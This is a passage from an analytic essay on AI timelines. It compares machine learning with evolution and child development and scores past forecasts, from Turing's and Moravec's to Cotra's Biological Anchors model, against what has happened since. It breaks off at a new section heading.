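Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, wanted AI to resemble animals more. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Squirrels learn from the consequences of their actions, without being shown the right answer. Language models learn what a person would write, and Sutton did not accept that this gives them useful prior knowledge. In his view, prior knowledge has to be a first guess that experience can confirm or correct, and he thought these models had no goal that would make one answer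 better than another.

This argument is more about learning than inheritance, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected that it leaves out evolution. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he gave the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes and cannot have learned to do so by trial and error. In a blog post that month, quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*, Karpathy called language models "ghosts", a "statistical distillation of humanity's documents". Engineers do not know how to run evolution, so they train models to imitate people's writing. He called this first stage of training, known as pretraining, "crappy evolution" because it gives the model a starting point for learning other things.

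Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way to learn, while pretraining mostly gives models facts. Karpathy thought pretraining gave models both, and that the facts might hinder them. He wanted to remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

Karpathy expected it to take about a decade before AI agents could work like an employee or an intern. He based this judgement on about 15 years in the field and on what agents still lacked, such as the ability to remember what somebody had told them, rather than on the zebra example. The decade has not run out, but within months he thought agents had improved dramatically. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he believed that coding agents had crossed a threshold in December 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports, in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*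 (2026), that by March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand, and that in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team.

In a 2015 talk, long before these interviews, Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he treats language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence, a more favorable view than calling them the wrong place to start.

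Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a way to tell inherited knowledge from general learning ability. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he accepted that evolution may have helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. He recalled LeCun's observation that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but added that they start with excellent eyesight. He thought that even at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. Because people still learn them from few examples, Sutskever concluded that people have a better method of learning than machines.

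This is a good argument against a large store of inherited knowledge, but not against inheritance altogether, since the learning method must itself have evolved. It also means that engineers may need to find one general principle instead of a long list of facts about the world. Sutskever thought this could be done and expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He also expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out". A year later they had not yet petered out, at least in mathematics and software, but his main forecast cannot be judged before the 2030s.

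### How much data a child gets

Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta's language model Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a figure Patel used in the Karpathy interview. That is about 11 trillion words, at least 100,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard. Some later models have trained on more than twice as much text.

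LeCun argued in 2024 that this comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each carries ten bytes a second:

2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.8 × 10⁷ s ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He put the training text of a large language model at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child had received 50 times as much data. In later talks he lowered his estimate of the child's intake to one byte a second per fibre, which makes the two totals similar. The lower figure fits the biology better. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues extrapolated from recordings of guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or a little over one megabyte.

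The table compares a four-year-old with Llama 3, counting each token as about four bytes of text. The last row uses an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people process only about ten bits a second when they think or act.

| What counts as the child's data | Child | Llama 3 | Who gets more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words heard | 10⁸ bytes | 6 × 10¹³ bytes | The model, about 600,000 times |
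| Optic nerve, LeCun's first figure | 10¹⁵ bytes | 6 × 10¹³ bytes | The child, about 20 times |
| Optic nerve, his later figure | 10¹⁴ bytes | 6 × 10¹³ bytes | The child, about twice |
| Information used in thought and action | 7 × 10⁷ bytes | 6 × 10¹³ bytes | The model, more than 800,000 times |

The answer varies by a factor of more than ten million across the rows, none of which is simply correct. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one moment to the next. LeCun replies that this repetition is what lets a system learn by predicting what comes next. But children who are born blind still learn to talk well, usually with only modest delays, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes language learnable.

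If LeCun is right to count visual input as training data, children are not especially sample-efficient, and there is less for inherited knowledge to explain. He therefore wants machines to learn from video. In October 2024 he thought human-level AI could take several years or a decade, and about a year later he left Meta to start a company that builds systems that learn this way.

Zador suggested calling the training of networks "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. On that view, a fair comparison between a child and a network would also count the experience of the child's ancestors, an astronomical number of animal lives. But that experience could reach the child only through a genome of at most 750 megabytes, about one eighty-thousandth as large as Llama 3's training text, so whatever infants inherit must be extremely useful for its size.

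### What machines can learn from little data

Experiments with small amounts of data avoid some of these counting problems. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. The first winner, a model from the University of Oslo, could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens. The Oslo model did somewhat worse on tests of understanding.

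That counts against the idea that learning grammar from the amount of language a child encounters requires innate knowledge of it. However, the best entries went through the same text many more times than any child could. Many teams gave their models easy text first, as parents tend to do with children, but this mostly did not help. In the 2024 round, the organisers also offered pictures with captions, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models. Entries that used more computation generally did better, so some of the reduction in data depended on using more computation.

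In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake (of the Frostbite paper) and two colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match words such as "ball" and "crib" with what was in view, and it picked the right picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67% on the same test. The network did much worse with pictures of objects from outside the child's home, so it had learned some words but couldn't apply them as flexibly as a toddler can. Still, it learned them without a built-in concept of an object or a list of the kind Marcus proposed.

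Large language models can also learn quickly after their main training. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. It could use an invented word correctly in a sentence after reading one definition. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and several hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Its translations into Kalamang were about as good as those of a person who had learned from the same materials. Other researchers later found that such models benefit mostly from the example sentences and hardly at all from the grammar explanations, which suggests that they were not using the book as a linguist would.

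Patel offered a calculation that may help to explain why models learn slowly in training but quickly from a prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store an average of only about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what is in its prompt to having the page in front of you. Patel's figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they are consistent with the experience that models answer questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in the prompt.

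Some tests are meant to be ones where knowing a lot doesn't help. François Chollet published one, called ARC, in 2019. He thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently somebody acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space that psychologists find in infants. Language models failed almost completely for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on some of the public examples, solved 76%, and 88% with far more computation. A harder version followed in March 2025, and the best scores on it rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in under a year.

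A third version appeared in March 2026. It puts the solver in an unfamiliar video game without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. The leading models scored below 1% at first. Models quickly came to do well on the earlier versions, so these scores are a poor guide to how long the gap will last. They show that a model can be excellent at working out a rule from examples somebody has chosen and still be very bad at finding out for itself how a new environment works.

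### Text as a substitute for inheritance

The argument assumed that a machine without an animal's inherited knowledge would have no quick way to make up for it. Pretraining on human text has turned out to do this for a wide range of cognitive work, because the text contains what its writers knew. That includes things no infant inherits, such as algebra and the rules of programming languages, so in this respect the text is a richer source of knowledge than the genome.

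Training on text substitutes less well for inherited knowledge when people know something but can't write it down, as with touch in robot learning. It also doesn't give models a child's ability to keep learning. A new employee picks up a company's habits over several months, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so developers have to compensate with notes, long prompts and further training.

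Another weakness is that practice on one kind of problem may not carry over to others. Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does very well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. He thought models were like the first student, but more extreme. In 2025 he still saw models fix a bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

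These weaknesses have delayed AI less than the argument implied, mostly because low sample efficiency matters little when samples are easy to get. The training text already existed, and in mathematics and programming, automatic checking lets models practice on many problems, even if they learn little from each.

Copying also matters, because every person has to learn to read from the beginning, while a company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as its computers can handle. If 100 million people use a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the training data comes to 150,000 tokens per user, about the length of a long novel. Human education is therefore far less efficient for each additional worker, even though it is far more efficient for each student.

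Patel accepts the premise about learning but no longer expects human-level AI to be far away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive because of it. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published that November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had come to believe that AI would soon do AI research as well as the best people. If he is right, poor sample efficiency won't hold AI back for long unless it also prevents AI from helping to find a better way to learn.

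## The opposing views: that evolution shows AI is near, or shows nothing about dates

Evolution has also given people reasons for optimism. Natural selection produced human beings without foresight or understanding. Engineers have both, so perhaps they should be able to produce human-level AI fairly soon. Alan Turing, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg and David Chalmers all argued along these lines. Others, most prominently the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think biological facts are almost useless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The four scoring questions apply equally to these views and the pessimistic ones.

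### Faster than natural selection

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it. He didn't expect the first attempt to work, so an experimenter would have to try one child machine after another and keep the better ones. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the genes, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

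Turing hoped that this would be quicker than evolution for two reasons. He called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and thought an experimenter could measure them more directly. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can also think of a change that will probably fix it, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

Turing's argument that an experimenter could work faster than evolution has held up very well, and gradient descent does much of what he wanted the experimenter to do. But being faster than evolution is a weak basis for predicting a date, because a process a million times as fast would still need about 3,000 years to do three billion years of work.

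Turing gave a date, but he didn't base it on evolution. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about 50 years, computers with a storage capacity of 10⁹ bits would play so well that an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he estimated that about 60 people could fill that storage in 50 years if they discarded none of their work.

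Ordinary personal computers had 10⁹ bits of storage by 2000, but nobody had a program that could play the game convincingly. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at one event, mostly because they made allowances for his age and English. The first strong results came about ten years later. In five-minute tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They also picked Meta's Llama 3.1 more often than the real person. Storing that model takes about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, 6,500 times what Turing allowed. Turing was therefore right about the hardware of 2000, but his software prediction was about 25 years too early. The weak premise was that 10⁹ bits would be enough for the program. Passing his test also requires much less than human-level AI.

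Good's 1962 forecast did use evolution, starting from a small lizard and arriving at 1978. But Muehlhauser also quotes a 1959 report in which Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989. Three years later, Good reached almost the same year with the lizard argument, which suggests that he was using it to explain a date he already believed in.

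In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. Nobody had built such a machine by any of these dates, so he was decades too early.

Good's weak premise was that the time evolution spent on each stage shows how hard that stage is for engineers. Engineers went straight to chess, text and mathematics, and they have yet to build a robot that can look after itself outdoors as a lizard does. His idea that a larger version of the same machine would be much more intelligent has held up better, since language models gained many abilities as companies enlarged them.

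### Moravec and raw computing power

Moravec (1976) wrote in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that since evolution had produced intelligent animals, people should have "great confidence" that they could do the same "in short order". He compared AI with flight. Steam engines were too heavy for aircraft, so inventors who relied on them struggled however clever their wings were, but "with enough power anything will fly". He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on clever shortcuts because their computers were about a million times too slow.

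One of his calculations treated the brain as 40 billion switches that can each change a thousand times a second, which made it about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10. In 1976, a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers of roughly that power. He expected prices to fall by a factor of 100 in five years and by another factor of ten in the next five:

1,000 computers × 100 × 10 = 1 million computers

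This put the hardware for human-level intelligence within reach by 1986, but it didn't arrive. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the power of a million-dollar computer still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. Prices had fallen by a factor of between 10 and 100, not the 1,000 he needed.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, presumably by John McCarthy, suggested a test that didn't depend on future hardware. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a single picture in about two days, and a newer model in nine hours. If computers lacked only speed, somebody should already have been able to show one that saw as well as a person, but very slowly, and nobody could. The comments also call Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false".

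McCarthy's test counts strongly against that claim, but much less against the idea that faster computers would help people to find solutions. AlexNet, the neural network behind the sudden improvement in image recognition in 2012, was trained on 1.2 million photographs, each processed about 90 times. If processing a photograph had taken an hour each time, training would have taken 12,000 years. It took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards.

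Moravec revised his figures repeatedly. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started with the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system. He compared its edge and motion detectors with computer-vision programs that did similar work, and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion operations per second, the speed of a Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. He then scaled up to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations per second, or ten thousand Crays. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

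| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | When he expected the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | In about 10 years, with a project on the scale of the Moon landings |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | In about 20 years, with the kind of effort that went into nuclear weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 for $10 million, and by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030 for $1,000 |

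Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast was very good, and if anything too cautious. In 2004, he noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. Sony's PlayStation 5, a $500 games console with a peak speed of about 10¹³ operations per second, came out in 2020, ten years before his date for a $1,000 machine that fast.

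Moravec's 2010 date in *Mind Children* was for the supercomputer, though people often describe it as his prediction for human-level AI. He put "human equivalence" 40 years away, in 2028, and seems to have expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about 50 years. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. A forecast of human-level AI for 2010 would have been wrong, but his later dates are still open.

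In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec stated his bridge premise, that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". This is partly right. AlexNet's two graphics cards had a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, within a factor of four of his 1988 figure for the brain, so machines began to see well at roughly the computing power he would have expected.

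But he had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, which is much less than it takes to create one. A machine that performs 10¹³ FLOP/s would need

2.1 × 10²⁵ / 10¹³ = 2.1 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 67,000 years

to match GPT-4's training. In 1988, most AI programs didn't go through a long and expensive training phase, so Moravec had little reason to include one. When supercomputers reached his target, nobody knew how to turn that power into human-level AI.

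### Legg, Chalmers and "before long"

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, discussed evolution in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Shulman and Bostrom report that he thought the computing needed to replicate all of evolution was far out of reach, but that engineers could retrace its progress in much less time and with much less computing. Like Shulman and Bostrom, he thought engineers could skip the history before nervous systems. Eric Baum thought some of the important progress came earlier, in the way the genome organises information. Legg also saw promise in selecting directly for intelligence, with tests that reward every small improvement.

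The weak premise is that somebody can write such tests. Rewarding small improvements at predicting text is easy and has improved language models greatly. But nobody has a test that does the same for general intelligence, so it is hard to say how much computing an engineer would save. The argument also gives no date by itself. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and only the first of those years has passed.

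The philosopher David Chalmers gave the optimistic argument its clearest form in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. That step has to overcome the selection effect, and even if intelligence was easy to evolve, it also requires that a problem blind evolution could solve isn't extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumption needs support from outside biology, such as evidence that AI researchers are good at finding new methods. Someone confident enough in the researchers no longer needs the evolutionary argument, because researchers that good could solve problems evolution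 couldn't.

"Before long" is also very vague. Chalmers took it to mean within centuries, so nobody can check the claim for a long time. He personally would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, and he gave it somewhat more than an even chance before 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on computing power because he thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. This makes him the most cautious of the five optimists. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, his argument will have been right, but the date he expected will have been too late.

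### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts of this kind. The essay is an imaginary conversation in which he argues with Moravec and other forecasters, including Open Philanthropy, the organisation behind Biological Anchors. In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky had himself written that the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself beyond human control was 2020.

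He argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. If H(t) is the computing available in year t, K(t) is what people know by then and R(K) is the computing they would need with that knowledge, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

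Forecasters can plot the growth of available computing power fairly well, as Moravec did. But nobody can plot the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, and nobody knows how much computing power a given level of knowledge would require. At most, evolution shows how much a designer with no knowledge would need. That requirement should fall as people learn more, so available computing power will probably meet it at some point, but the hardware trend alone doesn't reveal when.

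Yudkowsky argues that a brain's computation is a poor guide to R by comparing it with a brain's energy use. Nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because computers use electricity so differently from how brains use food. He thinks brains and computers use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison based on computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

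One difference between brains and computers is speed. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about 100 steps in a row, though billions of neurons work at once. A computer chip can do billions of steps in a row each second. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Some tasks that require a huge amount of computation in a brain may therefore need very little in a computer.

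But the comparison with watts is overstated. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an estimate based on power seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power and no better measure existed. AI does get steadily better with more computation, and it began to recognise objects and speech when computers came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's computing power. Computation is therefore a better guide than energy, though still a rough one.

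### The forecaster of 2006

The essay also contains what looks like the purest example of the long-search argument. In a scene set in "2006 or thereabouts", a character called "Somebody on the Internet" adds up all the computing done by brains before modern humans appeared. The total comes to 10⁴³ operations, and he concludes: "AGI isn't coming any time soon!" ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence.)

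This is Yudkowsky's paraphrase in a stylised dialogue, so it isn't good evidence of what anybody wrote. He gives no name or link, and says he has forgotten the exact figure but that it was "10^40-something". No original has been found. The closest known figure is in Baum's *What Is Thought?* (2004), which, as Shulman and Bostrom note, estimates that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Baum was counting creatures rather than operations. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of a garbled version of Baum's argument about the size of the search, but that is a guess. Karnofsky suspected that the commentator had meant the figure as an upper limit.

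If somebody did make the forecast, "not any time soon" is too vague to score. The bridge premise is easier to judge. Yudkowsky says he thought at the time that 10⁴³ was far too high an estimate of the computation engineers would need, although he didn't foresee that gradient descent would be the better method. He had good reason to think so. People rarely forget useful methods, so the least computation known to be enough to build a mind can only fall.

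He also offers a compromise to people who insist on using biology, which is to imagine a scale from the computing done by all of evolution to that done by a single brain. In 1960, people knew so little that, even with an unlimited computer, evolving a mind might have been the available method that needed the least computing. By 2021, gradient descent had reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards the single-brain end, and further discoveries should reduce it further. He calls the two ends "bad anchors", but using the scale at least requires forecasters to consider what engineers know.

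In Yudkowsky's own essay, the Open Philanthropy character objects that he can't say both that biology gives no information about the date and that a date based on biology is too late. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice to that". He replies that he learns very little from the biological estimate, and that he expects AI sooner than 2050, Open Philanthropy's median, for other reasons.

Some of his more specific expectations have fared badly. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a human brain, would stall at about the level people then imagined for GPT-4. Systems descended from that design can now do programming work that takes a skilled person a day. But his guess was about the exact GPT design with the training methods of 2021, and later systems also learn from problems with checkable answers, so the guess wasn't clearly wrong. He also doubted that "mixture of experts",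 a design that uses only part of a network for each word, would succeed, but many leading models now use it.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 assessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, finds that the change of method Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Progress has come mostly from more computing and steadily better algorithms. But Alexander credits him with reasoning that AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something better first. So far, the first seems to be happening. Yudkowsky's general objection can't be proved wrong in the way a predicted date can, because it is only that other people's dates will be unreliable.

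### Bounds instead of dates

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agrees with many of the criticisms. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation assumes, and he accepts that computing probably isn't the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Biological Anchors leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so he doesn't treat its most likely year as a best estimate.

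He uses it to decide which forecasts would be surprising. Cotra projects that by 2060 companies could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks, and that by 2100 they could afford as much computing as all animals in history have done. He would be at least mildly surprised if people had that much computing and decades to work out how to use it, but still hadn't built transformative AI.

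| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Estimates he could sympathise with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

These figures involve a good deal of judgement. Karnofsky would normally translate "mildly surprised" into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought people who predict something so extraordinary should bear the burden of proof.

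In the formula above, if a biological quantity B is at least as large as the computing engineers need, human-level AI should be possible by the time H(t) reaches B. This answers the claim that biology is irrelevant to dates, provided that engineers know how to use that much computing. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT would probably work with enough computing, while Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. They therefore disagree mostly about AI methods, and the evidence since 2021 favors Karnofsky.

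An upper bound can't show that an early date is implausible. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who gave a probability above 50% by 2036, because every case he had heard for such an early date required several uncertain things to go right. That was a judgement about engineering, made in 2021, and it now looks too cautious. None of his three dates has passed, so none of his probabilities can be scored yet.

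### Is training like evolution?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to a different part of the comparison. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes an outer process that searches from the inner program it finds. Evolution was the outer process that did all the design work for the human brain, and the finished brain can think without further evolution. Byrnes doubts that anybody will build human-level AI by having an automatic search design a whole thinking system that its engineers don't understand.

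His first reason is how engineers usually copy nature. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, then built something, tested it and improved it, rather than breeding generations of machines and keeping the best fliers. His second reason is that people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm.

He also explains why this should continue. Automatic search works best for programs that need little computing power but are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises trucks, because a computer can test millions of versions and no person could write one by hand. A learning algorithm may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so testing millions of versions is hopeless, but it usually relies on a few simple principles that a person can think of.

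Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with code written by engineers, who take the place of evolution, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a network. This greatly changes a forecast, because thirty years of a brain's computing come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. GPT-4's training already used about 20 times that much, so if Byrnes is right, engineers have had enough computing for several years and still lack a good enough learning algorithm. Neither the length of a childhood nor the age of life on Earth shows how long it will take to find one.

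Byrnes suggests that, even if the right algorithm is fairly simple, evolution could have taken a long time to produce a technological civilisation because early humans faced a chicken-and-egg problem. There was little point in sharing ideas if nobody was listening, or in listening if nobody had ideas to share. AI developers don't have this problem, because they can give a machine thousands of years of human culture from the start.

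Language models fit Byrnes's account only in part. People designed the transformer and the methods for training it, as he would expect. But training also produced ways of reasoning that nobody designed, and the finished models do research-level mathematics while their parameters stay fixed. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 could, in a sense, learn within a prompt, but he didn't think this would be enough for human-level AI, which he expects to keep changing itself as it works, as a person does. Models have gone much further without this than his argument suggested, although they still have trouble building up experience over months. He gave no date, and his main prediction is still unresolved.

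### Errors in both directions

Good and Dobelli both looked at the history of life, but Good expected human-level AI within 16 years and Dobelli expected it to take a million years. They hardly disagreed about the biology, but they disagreed about how much of that history engineers would have to repeat.

The problem with the method is how much freedom it gives the forecaster. At the pace of hardware progress that Shulman and Bostrom quoted, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, the 17 orders of magnitude between a lifetime and all of evolution amount to about 114 years. A forecaster can therefore move the date by more than a century by choosing which biological process training resembles, even if every estimate about neurons and worms is right. Somewhere in that range, a forecaster can find support for almost any expectation about AI. Mistakes in both directions would not by themselves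 make the method useless, since good weather forecasters also err both ways.

Moravec's case suggests that biological figures can help when they are used to compare a particular part of the nervous system with programs that do the same job. He made that comparison, so he got more out of his figure for the brain's computing power than Good got from the lizard. The figure was a reasonable guide to when machines might start to see, but he did badly when he treated that much computing power as enough to produce a mind. Even for vision, he needed somebody to find the right training method, and he could not have predicted from the retina when that would happen.

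## How the Biological Anchors forecast turned out

Biological Anchors is the most explicit attempt to use biology to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. It was also very influential. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey on AI timelines in which people relied on it more than on any source except their own judgement. Cotra published her assumptions in detail, so readers can check which ones were wrong. Her forecast of around 2050 now looks much too late, but the evolution anchor contributed very little to that error.

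### Six estimates of the computing required

Most of the anchors depend on how much computing a human brain does. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith published a report on this in 2020. One method was to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, and Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. That gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

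Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. She assumed that a transformative system would need ten times as much, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. To get from running such a system to training it, she used

training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the FLOP the system performs per second of experience, N is the number of pieces of feedback it needs, and H is how many seconds of experience it takes to get each piece. N grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters (as its 0.8th power), and she expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

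Cotra called H the effective horizon, and it was her largest source of uncertainty. H is small for next-word prediction, because each prediction can be checked at once, but large for learning to run a company, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and divided a range of one second to 32 years among three of her six anchors.

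| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
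| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor started from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in about 30 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from much more data than people do. She estimated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of anything below 10²⁷, reasoning that some company would probably have built a transformative system already if so little compute were enough. These adjustments raised the median to 10²⁸.

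Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives a different figure for the evolution anchor, 10⁴⁵. Erdil got that figure from the Earth's energy budget, so Alexander may have confused the two estimates, though his conclusions don't depend on it.

Biology plays a smaller part in the Biological Anchors forecast than the name suggests. The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and their main biological input is the computing power of the brain. Most of their other inputs come from experience with training neural networks.

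### From computing to a date

Cotra then projected how much computing a developer could afford. She multiplied three quantities to get effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the GDP of a leading economy. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the computing needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

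The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that lies below that year's effective compute. Cotra assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century if it required more compute than the evolution anchor.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post by Alexander, gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's personal median was 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that she moved it to 2040 in August 2022. By early 2026, Alexander thought her median was probably even earlier.

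Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research. Alexander gives Davidson's median as 2043, while John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, gives the original model's date as 2040. The dates probably differ because 2043 is a median over many uncertain inputs and 2040 comes from one central set of inputs.

None of these dates has passed, so for now only Cotra's inputs can be scored. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, the 10% chance Cotra gave it will get a Brier score of 0.81, which is very bad.

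### What grew faster than expected

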